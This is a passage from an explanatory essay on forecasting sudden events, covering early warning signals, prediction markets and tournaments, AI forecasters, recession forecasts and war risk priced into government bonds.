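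A population that collapses by chance has to cross the threshold through a quick run of losses, since it would otherwise recover. The run of losses looks like high autocorrelation, and the unusual distance from normal raises the variance. These signals would not have justified predicting the collapse shortly beforehand, because most populations in the same position recover. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) argues that any large chance deviation shows the same pattern, whether or not a collapse follows.

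The name of the fallacy comes from a criminal trial in California. The prosecution argued that an innocent person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching the culprit's description, and the lower courts treated this as proof of guilt. But in a city of millions, several innocent people may match. Similarly, historical records contain many stable systems, and researchers who pick out the ones that collapsed will find some that collapsed by chance but seem to have given warning. This weakens the evidence from the ancient climate, since researchers chose those eight cases because an abrupt change had happened. It is less of a problem for the lake, where researchers caused the change themselves and had a second lake for comparison.

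Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signs of collapse but never tip. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that even simple ecological models can collapse without the most common signs. Predicting whether signs will appear requires understanding the mathematical structure of the collapse, which researchers often work out only after it has happened.

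### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently avoided the selection error by testing the signs on both systems that collapsed and systems that did not. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) uses temperatures recorded every 20 minutes inside ten beehives in northern Italy. Five of the hives were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five.

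Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but similar trends appeared in the healthy ones. The researchers scored each sign by how often it ranked a collapsing hive above a surviving one, so guessing would score 0.5. Variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. With daily averages instead of the 20-minute readings, they scored 0.32 and 0.48. The best sign was a falling average temperature, at 0.66. With five hives in each group, there are only 25 pairs, so none of these scores is precise.

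Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies approaching collapse, to find out how much data an observer would need to see it coming. They found no lasting significant sign in a year of measurements at any sampling rate. In an idealised record of 10,000 days, the signs became significant after about 1,600 days, or more than four years, but colonies with mites can collapse within one or two years.

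Results for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, are more contested. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports a loss of stability in both measurements and climate models, and suggests that the circulation could reach a tipping point much earlier than the models project. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) tested the standard warning signs on 100,000 simulated histories, half of which ended in collapse. The signs had no predictive skill 200 years ahead, and the collapsing histories were statistically indistinguishable from the others until shortly before they collapsed. In *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, Lohmann (2025) adds that the circulation may collapse in stages. Different measurements show different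 trends in his model, which makes it hard to tell whether a partial or a full collapse is coming, or when.

These findings don't contradict each other, because stability can fall while the date of the event remains unknown. A government therefore has reason to worry but can't plan for a specific date.

Tests on land ecosystems have also found only modest skill. *Global assessment of terrestrial water cycle resilience* (2026) compared satellite records of soil moisture and vegetation with past abrupt changes, and found "limited but non-negligible" extra skill from combining the signs with information about the environment. *Limitations of early warning signals* (Knecht, Lotcheris and colleagues, 2025) tested the signs on recorded forest diebacks around the world and also reported limits to the usual methods. Some of the problem lies in the data. *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based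 resilience indicators* (Liu, Morr and colleagues, 2026) found that missing measurements and extreme values can distort the results.

Some newer methods do better in controlled settings. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* tests a new method on a random process whose variance rises steadily but which has no threshold. The usual measure of a rising trend was about as high as in systems approaching a threshold, while the new method raised no false alarms in 100 runs. But when the noise was correlated over time, as in the beehives, the new method's estimate of the threshold's location became much less accurate.

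### How to tell which model applies

An observer can start by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals between past events of the same kind by their average. If the hazard rate is constant, this ratio is 1. A ratio well below 1 suggests that something builds up to a threshold, as in the dam example, where the ratio is 0.32 at ten units. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the hazard rate varies between cases or over time. With only ten intervals, chance can easily shift the ratio by 0.3 in either direction. *Classifying absence seizure generation mechanisms* (2025) presents a method for identifying the type of transition that starts an epileptic seizure in rats from waiting times and trends in variance and autocorrelation.

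When a build-up is visible, how much the forecast narrows depends partly on whether past events happened at similar levels of build-up. If lakes of a certain type all turned murky at about the same level of pollution, the threshold is known, and the forecast for the next lake will narrow as pollution rises. If they turned murky at very different levels, the next lake's threshold is unknown, and measuring its pollution precisely won't help much.

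*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that by choosing what to measure and where to set the alarm, researchers can find signs that are accurate for past tipping points but fail on future ones. An observer should therefore make these choices in advance and count false alarms. The measurements must also stop before the event, because the transition itself raises variance and autocorrelation. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* found that some studies did not ensure this.

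An event can be close even when no warning signs have appeared. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that the usual signs may appear only very close to the threshold, depending on which part of a system one observes. It can also help to observe a different system, since *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* finds cases in which one system drives another and only the driving system gives early warning.

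Forecasters can also check whether the people closest to past events saw them coming. If company managers knew about a default months ahead, outsiders may be able to get that kind of information before the next one. Better access would not have helped if the managers were as surprised as everyone else.

These checks are weakest for an event that has never happened before, because there are no past intervals to compare and no earlier crossings to show where the threshold lies. Even with a perfect record of progress, a forecaster would know how fast the system is approaching the threshold but not how far it still has to go.

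## Forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same questions, such as whether a government will fall by 1 June, and the organisers score them afterwards. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents corresponds roughly to a 30% probability. Both produce dated forecasts, so researchers can measure how accuracy changes as the outcome approaches. The results depend heavily on which forecasts they compare.

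### Comparing different questions

The simplest test pools all the forecasts and checks whether the later ones are more accurate. *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, by the blogger niplav, does this for about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two websites where hobbyists forecast for reputation instead of money. Forecasts made further ahead had very slightly worse Brier scores on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.02) and very slightly better ones on PredictionBook (−0.02).

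niplav then gave each question a single average score and compared short questions with long ones. The correlations were −0.01 on Metaculus, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.05 on PredictionBook. If anything, questions that stayed open longer received better forecasts. A slightly larger set of 47,548 PredictionBook forecasts shows the same oddity. Forecasts made less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, and those made more than five years ahead had 0.140.

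These figures more likely arise because people ask different questions about the distant future than because they predict it at least as well as the near future. Suppose Ann forecasts whether the central bank will raise interest rates next Thursday and whether a particular country will leave the United Nations within six years. She gives the rate rise 50% and the departure 2%. The bank raises rates and the country stays, so she scores 0.25 on the one-week question and 0.0004 on the six-year question. She knows far less about the world in six years than about next Thursday, but the six-year question is easier because countries almost never leave the United Nations.

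Suppose Ann then updates both forecasts. The day before the bank's decision, she raises the first to 80%, which scores 0.04. A week before the six years are up, she lowers the second to 0.1%, which scores almost exactly 0. She has become more accurate on each question, but the scores of her three forecasts from the last week before resolution average about 0.10, far worse than the 0.0004 she scored six years ahead. Pooling the forecasts therefore makes Ann look worse as the date approaches. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and niplav suspects that it explains the PredictionBook result.

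Comparing forecasts within one question avoids the problem, because the subject stays the same. niplav fitted a line to the scores on each question and averaged the lines, giving more weight to questions with more forecasts. Brier scores were worse by about 0.003 on Metaculus and 0.0025 on PredictionBook for each day earlier a forecast was made. A forecast made a month earlier was therefore worse by about 0.09 and 0.07 respectively, which is large compared with the average score of about 0.17.

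The lines can't be extended far, because for forecasts made a little over a year ahead they give scores above 1, the worst possible score. niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead forecasts become no better than guessing. The pooled Metaculus forecasts gave 3.6 years with one type of curve and 75 days with another, so they don't establish how far ahead people can forecast.

### Three years of geopolitical forecasts

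The most detailed evidence on how forecasts change while a question is open comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Augenblick and Rabin also analysed this tournament. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) covers 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 volunteers made over three years on 344 questions, which stayed open for 114 days on average. The volunteers belonged to the Good Judgment Project, which beat four rival teams so clearly that IARPA stopped funding the others after two years.

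Moore and colleagues defined a volunteer's confidence in each forecast as the probability given to the outcome the volunteer thought most likely. Average confidence was 65.4%, and that outcome happened 63.3% of the time. Accuracy rose from 57% in the first month of the tournament to 76% in the last, but the questions had also changed, so Moore and colleagues compared forecasts within the same question. Confidence and accuracy still rose together as the closing date approached, with confidence always slightly higher.

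New information can raise confidence more than accuracy. Moore and colleagues cite a 1965 experiment in which psychologists became more confident in their diagnoses as they read more of a patient's life history, without a matching gain in accuracy.

Much of the uncertainty lasted until the end. The average Brier score was 0.14 in the last week of a question and 0.10 on its last day. Moore and colleagues compare this with a score of 0.13 for weather forecasters predicting the next day's rain.

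The volunteers made their largest errors when they gave extreme forecasts soon after a question opened. They gave an outcome a 100% chance in 7.8% of their forecasts, and were right in 84% of those cases. When they gave 95%, they were right 90% of the time. Among volunteers who worked alone, an hour of probability training before the tournament year reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and the benefit lasted all year.

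These volunteers had regular scores and feedback, which most experts lack. Moore and colleagues compare them with the political experts in an earlier survey by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Experts who forecast long-term outcomes in their own field were overconfident by more than 20 percentage points, while people who forecast short-term outcomes outside their field were overconfident by about 3. The two groups differed in both expertise and time horizon, so the horizon alone may not explain the gap. Still, the experts' uncertainty about the distant future was too narrow.

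### Accuracy that comes from the calendar

Moore and colleagues note that forecasters become more accurate as they gain information, even if that information is "simply the passage of time". Forecasts of sudden events can therefore improve just because time has passed.

Suppose Ann forecasts whether each of 1,000 volcanoes like the one in the earlier examples will erupt within five years. She starts at 41% for each. At the start of the fifth year, 656 are still quiet, and her forecast for each is 10%. During that year, 66 of the 656 erupt.

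| Volcanoes still quiet after four years | Brier score of the first forecast (41%) | Brier score with one year left (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| The 590 that stay quiet | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| The 66 that erupt in the fifth year | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| All 656 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Ann's average score halves within the same questions, much as accuracy improved on Metaculus and in the IARPA tournament, and she is calibrated throughout. But for the 66 volcanoes that erupt in the fifth year, her last forecast is much worse than her first.

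Accuracy can therefore rise over the life of a question even if forecasters had no warning of the event. To check whether they did, researchers would have to look separately at the questions that resolved "yes", or convert each forecast into a hazard rate. A 12% forecast implies a hazard rate of about 1% a month with twelve months left and about 6% a month with two months left. So if the forecast stays at 12% while ten months pass without the event, the forecaster has raised their estimate of the monthly risk about sixfold.

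### Prices far from resolution

Prediction markets are now large enough for researchers to compare prices by topic and by time to resolution. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) measures calibration as a slope, using 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. At a slope of 1, contracts pay out as often as their prices imply. Above 1, prices are too close to 50%, so favourites win more often than their prices imply and outsiders less often. Below 1, prices are too extreme.

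On Kalshi, the average slope was 1.32 at horizons longer than a month and 0.99 in the last hour. Prices were therefore too cautious at long range, and much of the error disappeared later. In sports, the slope was 1.74 at horizons longer than a month but stayed between 0.90 and 1.10 over the last two days.

Political prices were too close to 50% on both exchanges at almost every distance from resolution. Between two days and a month before resolution, the slope on Kalshi was 1.83. Going by the slope alone, a political contract that trades at 70 cents in that period pays out about 83% of the time, and one at 10 cents pays out about 2% of the time. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hour, when their slope was 0.69, so a contract at 90 cents would pay out about 82% of the time. These figures are rough, since Le estimates that about half of the variation between slopes is noise.

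*The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern in 188,509 Polymarket markets. The overall slope was 1.11, and prices were more cautious further from resolution. Brier scores were still about 40% better than a no-skill benchmark, with the largest improvement in politics (57%) and the smallest in sports (26%). *Empirical Calibration of Polymarket*, a smaller analysis of 7,661 markets, also finds that calibration improves closer to resolution.

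On Manifold, where people trade with play money, prices tend to overstate the chance of "yes". *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* estimates that they are about 8 percentage points too high early in a market's life, 6 at the midpoint and 1 near resolution. If an embassy treated a 10-cent price as a 10% probability, either kind of error would give it more false alarms than it expected. At Le's slope for political contracts, about 98 in 100 contracts at that price would resolve "no", instead of 90.

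Part of the early error may arise because correcting it ties up money for too long, whatever traders know. Suppose they all believe that a war has a 2% chance of starting within two years, and the contract trades at 5 cents. Betting against the war costs 95 cents and pays 98 cents on average, a gain of about 3% over two years. Traders could earn more in a savings account, so nobody corrects the price. In the last week before the deadline, 3% is an excellent return, so traders bet against the war and the price falls to match their estimate.

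*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tests this explanation with language models as traders. The effect is hard to isolate in real markets because traders also know less about distant events. In the experiment, extending the time to resolution from four days to two years made prices less accurate and reduced trading. Paying interest on the models' positions removed about 83% of the loss in accuracy. Human traders may behave differently, but the result suggests that some of the narrowing in real markets happens because traders have more reason to act on what they already know as resolution approaches.

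Market prices thus tend to be too moderate, whereas the tournament volunteers' forecasts were slightly too extreme. Le also cites Baron and others, who found that pushing underconfident forecasts towards 0 or 1 can improve them.

### AI forecasters

The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as the best human ones. Most are general language models run by a program that has them research the question. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

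In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, humans took the top two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, reported in August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

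The Forecasting Research Institute came to a similar conclusion in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is the institute's running comparison of AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute is comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts collected in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The objection doesn't apply to Wilson's comparison, in which both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

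A forecaster can match human experts without knowing more than the market. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price on its market questions, and Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether they improved on it. By 11 August 2026, the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median. None reliably beat the price after an adjustment for the number of tests, and 442 did worse.

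*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' forecasts with Kalshi prices at different times before resolution. Both became more accurate as resolution approached. Several of the leading models had better Brier scores than the market far ahead of resolution, but the market overtook them near resolution because traders absorbed breaking news faster.

Yang and colleagues therefore excluded forecasts from the last three hours before resolution, when access to live news matters more than reasoning. On the remaining forecasts, the best model, GPT-5, had an average Brier score of 0.184 against the market's 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. Betting $1 on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per market on average. The trading agents in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) also stop three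 hours before resolution, for the same reason.

An early advantage helps someone who needs time to act. But the models had access to the market price as well as the news, so part of their advantage may have come from correcting prices that were too cautious. In Le's study, sports prices were most cautious long before the event, and 76% of the events in the test were sports. The test covers only events that resolved before 11 October 2025, and newer models may show a different pattern.

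AI forecasts also cost little. Astral Codex Ten asked one system, FutureSearch, whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7% after five minutes, for $8. At that price, a government could get forecasts of 200 unlikely events for $1,600 a week, including events that no official currently suspects. Such forecasts could reduce the selection bias in tournament records.

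The forecasts would still need to be good, and most tests provide little evidence about unusual events. A second AI system gave an 8.8% chance that infections would halve, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is weak evidence, because they may all reason from the same history of failed attempts to cure the common cold. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less data on how such systems handle long-term, society-wide or very strange events.

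### Why the averages say little about sudden breaks

Most tournament and market questions concern events with a scheduled date, such as football matches, rather than events that could happen on any day, such as coups. Sports account for two thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data. Le sorts contracts by topic and time to resolution, and Yang and colleagues report their events by category, but neither study separates the two kinds of event.

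The choice of questions also excludes many of the most important cases. IARPA wanted difficult questions, so it avoided events that seemed to have less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. None of Ann's 240 questions in the earlier example would have qualified at the start, when she gave each of them 5%. Sixty of them would have become eligible only after the first news, when she raised them to 20%. A tournament with this rule starts recording forecasts of such events only after the first warning, so it cannot show how often they happen without one.

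Le's analysis has a similar gap. It leaves out trades below 5 cents and above 95 cents, partly because the smallest possible price change has an outsized effect there. This is sensible for measuring calibration in general, but contracts on wars and coups usually trade below 5 cents in quiet times, so the study can't show whether those prices are too low.

Sudden changes can also be hard to define in advance. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* describes a Kalshi contract on which AI model would be top-ranked on 30 April 2026. The rules did not name the ranking that would decide it, and the researchers excluded the contract. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that forecasting platforms are well calibrated on short-term, well-specified questions, but says it is unclear whether they are also well calibrated on distant and vaguely defined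 ones.

Some tournaments included questions about sudden events. IARPA's included one on whether North Korea would carry out another nuclear test before March 2014, and the Metaculus Cup has included one on whether the United States would attack Iran. Forecasting questions about Russia's surprise invasion of Ukraine were also open before it began in 2022. But a few such questions have little effect on an average over hundreds, and the average can improve even if forecasts get worse before every surprise, as the volcano cases show.

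The clearest published result about a surprise comes from a working paper by three economists, one of them from the US Federal Reserve, described in Bloomberg's *Kalshi Fed Forecasts Are as Good as Wall Street’s, Study Says* (2026). Kalshi, a prediction market, was about as accurate as professional forecasters on the Fed's interest rate decisions, and more accurate when the Fed made an unexpectedly large cut. So a market can give weight to an outcome that professionals discount. However, traders knew the date of the decision and only had to judge what it would be.

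A 2022 tournament asked about longer-term dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Equal accuracy doesn't show whether the two groups foresaw the surprises or missed them.

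Newer markets may provide better evidence. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket that track risks such as wars and bank failures, with $3.8 billion in total trading. 199 of them are about conflicts and resolve daily or weekly. The price of a contract on whether a strike will happen this week is close to a direct estimate of the hazard rate. It doesn't drift down as a distant deadline approaches, and traders get their money back within days.

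A long series of such contracts would let researchers measure lead time and false alarms for the same conflict. It would still miss attacks that nobody expected, because traders have little reason to bet on a conflict every week until it is in the news.

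## Recession forecasts and bond prices before wars

Economists publish growth forecasts for the same countries every month, whether or not anyone suspects a recession, and investors trade government bonds in peace as well as in war. These records therefore avoid the selection bias of tournament questions. But neither gives the probability of a sudden break directly, because a growth forecast is usually a single estimate, and a bond price reflects both the chance of a war and the losses investors expect from it.

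### Twenty-four forecasts of the same year

Consensus Economics surveys forecasters about each country's annual growth, monthly in most countries, from January of the previous year to December of the year being forecast. Most countries therefore have 24 average forecasts, called the consensus, for each year. In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) followed the consensus for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a fall in a country's annual output, which occurred in 153 of 1,306 country-years (12%).

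| Forecast made in | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms | Share of predicted recessions that happened | Average overestimate of growth in the 153 recession years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 38% | 5.9 points |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 44% | 4.8 points |
| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 76% | 2.0 points |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 78% | 0.4 points |

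Forecasts for a recession year improve as the year approaches, but most of the improvement comes after it has begun. At the start of the year before, the average forecast is about 3% growth in advanced economies and 4.5% in emerging ones, almost the same as for any other year. Around the middle of the year before, it starts to fall below the forecasts for other years. It then declines in small steps and reaches the true figure, about −2% in advanced economies and −3% in emerging ones, only in December of the recession year.

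Forecasts can respond to a recession late, as they did in the United States in 2008. The recession began in December 2007, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions. Loungani and Tamirisa (2009), in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?*, report that the consensus forecast for 2008 growth started at about 3% in January 2007 and was still about 1¾% in September 2008, nine months into the recession, after rising for a while that summer. It dropped decisively only in the last quarter of the year.

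In April of the year before each recession, the International Monetary Fund's forecasts missed 147 of the 153 recessions, and the consensus forecasts missed 148. The errors in the two sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.9.

The 153 recessions in the sample are not all independent cases, because 40 of them happened in 2009, when one financial crisis hit most of the world. Those 40 also make the recent forecasting record look better, since the crisis was already widely reported by April 2009. By April of the recession year, the consensus had foreseen 25 of the 70 recessions before 2008 and 59 of the 83 since then.

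### Why the forecasts move so slowly

Forecasters miss booms as well as recessions. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasts for boom years also started near the average, and in December of the boom year they were still about 1.5 percentage points too low. In both cases, forecasters seem to predict close to normal growth until the evidence compels them to change.

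Staying close to the average is reasonable for a forecaster who knows little. Predicting extreme years as often as they happen, without knowing which years they would be, would lead to larger errors. Loungani and Tamirisa found that forecasts made a year ahead cluster around the average for all countries and years, and spread out as the year gets closer. Ann's 240 forecasts also spread out, starting together at 5% and then moving to 0%, 20% or 60%. Forecasts become more varied as a group when each one becomes more certain.

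Slow revision is harder to justify, because the last change in a rational forecast should not help anyone predict the next one. An and colleagues tested this on all 1,306 cases. When the consensus forecast fell by one point between October and the following April, it fell by about another 0.35 points, on average, over the next six months. A reader could have improved on the consensus by making each revision larger, much as participants in the card experiment should have reacted more to strong evidence.

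Recession years alone can't provide this test because they are chosen by their outcome, which is also why forecasts collected only before wars tend to rise. Forecasters lowered their figures between April and October by about 1.6 points more in recession years than in others, but nobody knew in April which years would be recessions.

An and colleagues suggest three explanations for the slow revisions and do not choose between them. Forecasters may lack information, because data arrive late and models handle extreme years badly. They may lose more reputation from predicting a recession that doesn't come than they gain from predicting one that does. Or they may be slow to accept news of any kind. Forecasters also miss booms, which counts somewhat against the second explanation because it concerns only recessions. The results hardly changed when An and colleagues left out recessions that followed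 a currency or debt crisis, so those crises don't explain the pattern. Errors are larger when a recession follows a banking crisis. Loungani and Tamirisa put them at 3.0 points in advanced economies, against 1.3 for recessions in general.

### How uncertain forecasters say they are

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks its members for a single growth forecast and for the probability that growth will fall in each of several ranges, so their stated uncertainty can be compared with their errors. *Subjective and Ex Post Forecast Uncertainty* (Clements 2012) makes this comparison for annual growth from 1983 to 2010.

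| Quarters ahead | Average stated standard deviation | Standard deviation of the consensus error | Outcomes inside forecasters' 90% ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01 points | 1.60 points | 61% |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 64% |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 77% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 95% |

Forecasters' stated uncertainty shrinks by about half, while their errors shrink by more than four fifths. They are therefore overconfident a year or more ahead, when a warning would be most useful, and underconfident in the last few months.

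Much of the fall in the errors comes from how annual growth is calculated. It compares the average output of one year with the average of the year before, so growth in the first quarter counts four times as much as growth in the last quarter, because it raises output for the rest of the year. Clements calculated that if each quarter's growth were pure chance, the uncertainty about the whole year would drop from 83% of its starting level to 56% once the first quarter's figure was known, and to 15% by the last quarter. The actual errors fell to 18%. By then the forecasters are mostly adding up quarters that have already happened, so we can learn little from their accuracy about whether they could see a recession coming.

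When Clements repeated the calculation without the surveys from 2007 onwards, the typical error eight quarters ahead fell from 1.60 to 1.21 points, while the stated standard deviation barely moved, from 1.01 to 1.03. The worst recession in the sample had almost no effect on how uncertain forecasters said they were. In January 2008 the consensus forecast for American growth in 2009 was about 3%, but actual growth was about −3%. The error was about six times the standard deviation that forecasters usually stated that far ahead.

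Changes in stated uncertainty don't identify the dangerous years either. *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys* (Del Negro, Casarin and Bassetti, 2022) found no relationship in the same survey, close to two years ahead, between how uncertain forecasters said they were about growth and how accurate they turned out to be. This was true both across forecasters and over time. *Are macroeconomic density forecasts informative* (Clements, 2018) found that even at the shortest horizons, the survey's combined probabilities did no better than a forecast that always assumed the past average level of uncertainty.

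The errors also show that a forecast of positive growth can be a warning. An and colleagues count a recession as foreseen only if the consensus is below zero, which roughly means requiring a 50% chance that output will fall. Suppose errors eight quarters ahead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A 3% growth forecast then implies about a 3% chance that output will fall, and a 1% forecast implies a 27% chance. Someone who needs to act at 20% would treat the 1% forecast as a warning, but An and colleagues would still count a miss if a recession followed. With the forecasters' own stated spread, the chances would be about 0.15% and 16%, so that person would get no warning.

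A lower threshold could therefore have given some warning of a recession from the second half of the year before, when forecasts begin to fall below normal. It would also have produced more false alarms than the table shows. In April of that year it would have helped much less, because most forecasts for recession years still looked like forecasts for any other year.

### Disagreement among forecasters

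Forecasters might disagree more with one another before a recession even if they don't report more uncertainty. Loungani, Stekler and Tamirisa tested this with consensus data for 78 countries from 1989 to 2008 in *How Well Are Recessions and Recoveries Forecast?* They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the individual forecasts, and estimated how far disagreement departed from normal in each of the 12 months before a recession.

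In advanced economies, disagreement before a recession differed from its usual level by −0.06 to +0.03 points. Only the differences two and three months before the recession were even weakly distinguishable from chance, and in those months forecasters disagreed slightly less than usual. In emerging economies, all 12 estimates were positive, between 0.02 and 0.15 points, but none was distinguishable from zero. Disagreement was clearly higher only once a recession had begun, by 0.35 points in emerging economies and 0.02 in advanced ones. Loungani and colleagues conclude that disagreement is not a good predictor of recessions.

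Disagreement among forecasters also falls as the forecast year gets closer, by about 0.01 points a month in advanced economies. Before a typical recession there, forecasters converged much as they do before a normal year. Forecasters who read the same data can make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they know what is coming.

### War risk in bond prices

A government bond promises fixed payments. When investors start to doubt that the government will pay in full, the bond's price falls and its yield (the return to someone who buys at the new price) rises. Because wars can ruin public finances, yields are a rough record of how much danger investors saw, including in periods with no surviving opinion surveys.

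*Market anticipations of conflict onsets* (Chadefaux, 2017) uses bond yields to estimate the perceived risk of wars between and within states from 1816 to 2007. Investors tended to underestimate the risk and then react with surprise. If they had seen a war coming, yields should have risen beforehand and reacted little to the outbreak. Investors did not get better at anticipating wars over the two centuries, and wars involving democracies caused larger shocks.

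Chadefaux also suggests why surprise might be common even if people take danger seriously. When many people expect a war, governments may do something to prevent it. Wars that nobody expected would then make up an unusually large share of those that happen. A forecast that prevented a war would look like a false alarm in the record.

Estimating how much risk investors perceived takes more assumptions. Margalef (2024), in *Disaster Risk through Investors' Eyes*, compares bond prices in about 50 countries with the prices that growth and inflation would imply, and attributes the gap to disaster risk. To turn the gap into a probability of war, the model uses the record of earlier wars, in which 95 wars between states led to 45 defaults. By this estimate, investors saw little chance of such a war in Ukraine two months before Russia's invasion of 24 February 2022. They showed some concern in the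 last month and a half, but the estimated probability stayed fairly low even after Russia recognised Donetsk and Luhansk as independent on 21 February, and rose sharply only after the invasion began.

Other factors affecting Ukrainian bonds may also contribute to the gap, so the probabilities are approximate. Still, a low estimate before the event is better evidence of surprise than a jump alone.

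Investors have sometimes noticed the danger earlier. Waldenström and Frey (2007), in *Using Markets to Measure Pre-War Threat Assessments*, studied sudden changes in Nordic bond yields between 1938 and early 1940 and found that perceived war risk rose significantly around major events connected with the war. Historians had generally held that few people in the region perceived a much greater threat of war in those years.

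*Wars, threats, and the sovereign bond market* (Federle, Greenwood and colleagues, 2026) builds an index of foreign-currency government bonds for more than 90 countries from over 300,000 monthly prices since 1822. Wars on a country's own territory cause sharp losses on its bonds and make default more likely, and a war shock of one standard deviation lowers the return on a worldwide portfolio by five percentage points. Military threats also lower the prices of the threatened state's bonds but don't affect those of the threatening state, so investors respond to danger before any fighting starts.

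### Why a price jump doesn't prove a mistake

Suppose a bond is worth 100 if peace lasts and 80 if war breaks out. Ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk, investors who see a 5% chance of war will pay 99, and the price will fall by 19 points if war comes. Investors who see a 50% chance will pay 90, and the price will fall by 10. The fall equals the loss from war multiplied by one minus the probability that investors had given it. Margalef's claim that there would be no strong reaction to a war that investors had accurately anticipated therefore holds only if they were almost certain of it.

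When peace lasts, the price rises from 99 to 100. If the 5% forecast is right, 5 out of 100 such crises end in war, and investors lose 95 points in total. They gain one point in each of the other 95, so they break even. A historian who looks only at the five wars will find a large fall every time and may conclude that investors had overlooked the risk.

Rexer, Kapstein and Rivera (2023) raise this objection against Chadefaux in *Pricing Conflict Risk*. They compared daily bond prices in 44 countries that had a total of 313 outbreaks of violence between 2004 and 2020 with prices in countries that had none. They defined an outbreak as the first violent incident between two groups in a country, or a deadly one after an unusually long lull. Bond prices fell by 1.2 points, on a scale where 100 is face value, within 15 days of the 91 outbreaks that involved government forces. Fighting between other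 armed groups and attacks on civilians had no measurable effect, although attacks on civilians received the most news coverage.

They then calculated how far prices would have fallen if investors had recognised each conflict at once and known how often conflicts happen and what they cost. They estimated that a conflict lowers national income by 5.8% in each year it lasts, and that countries are in conflict 14% of the time. On these figures, the price would have fallen by 1.55 points. It actually fell by 14% of that amount on the first day and had fallen by 76% of it by day 15.

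The shortfall has several possible explanations. Investors may have thought that a conflict costs 4.4% of income a year instead of 5.8%. They may have been only about 80% sure after 15 days that a real conflict was under way. Or they may have put the risk of conflict beforehand at about 35%, so prices already reflected more of the bad news. In that case investors overestimated the danger, the opposite of what Chadefaux concluded. Rexer and colleagues think a small error about cost is more likely than a large error about probability. They add that on many days the estimate of the fall was too uncertain to rule out correct pricing.

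Errors about cost matter for older wars too. Rexer and colleagues mention that in the opening weeks of the First World War, investors, like political leaders, believed the soldiers would be home before autumn. Investors can foresee a war and still misjudge how long it will last.

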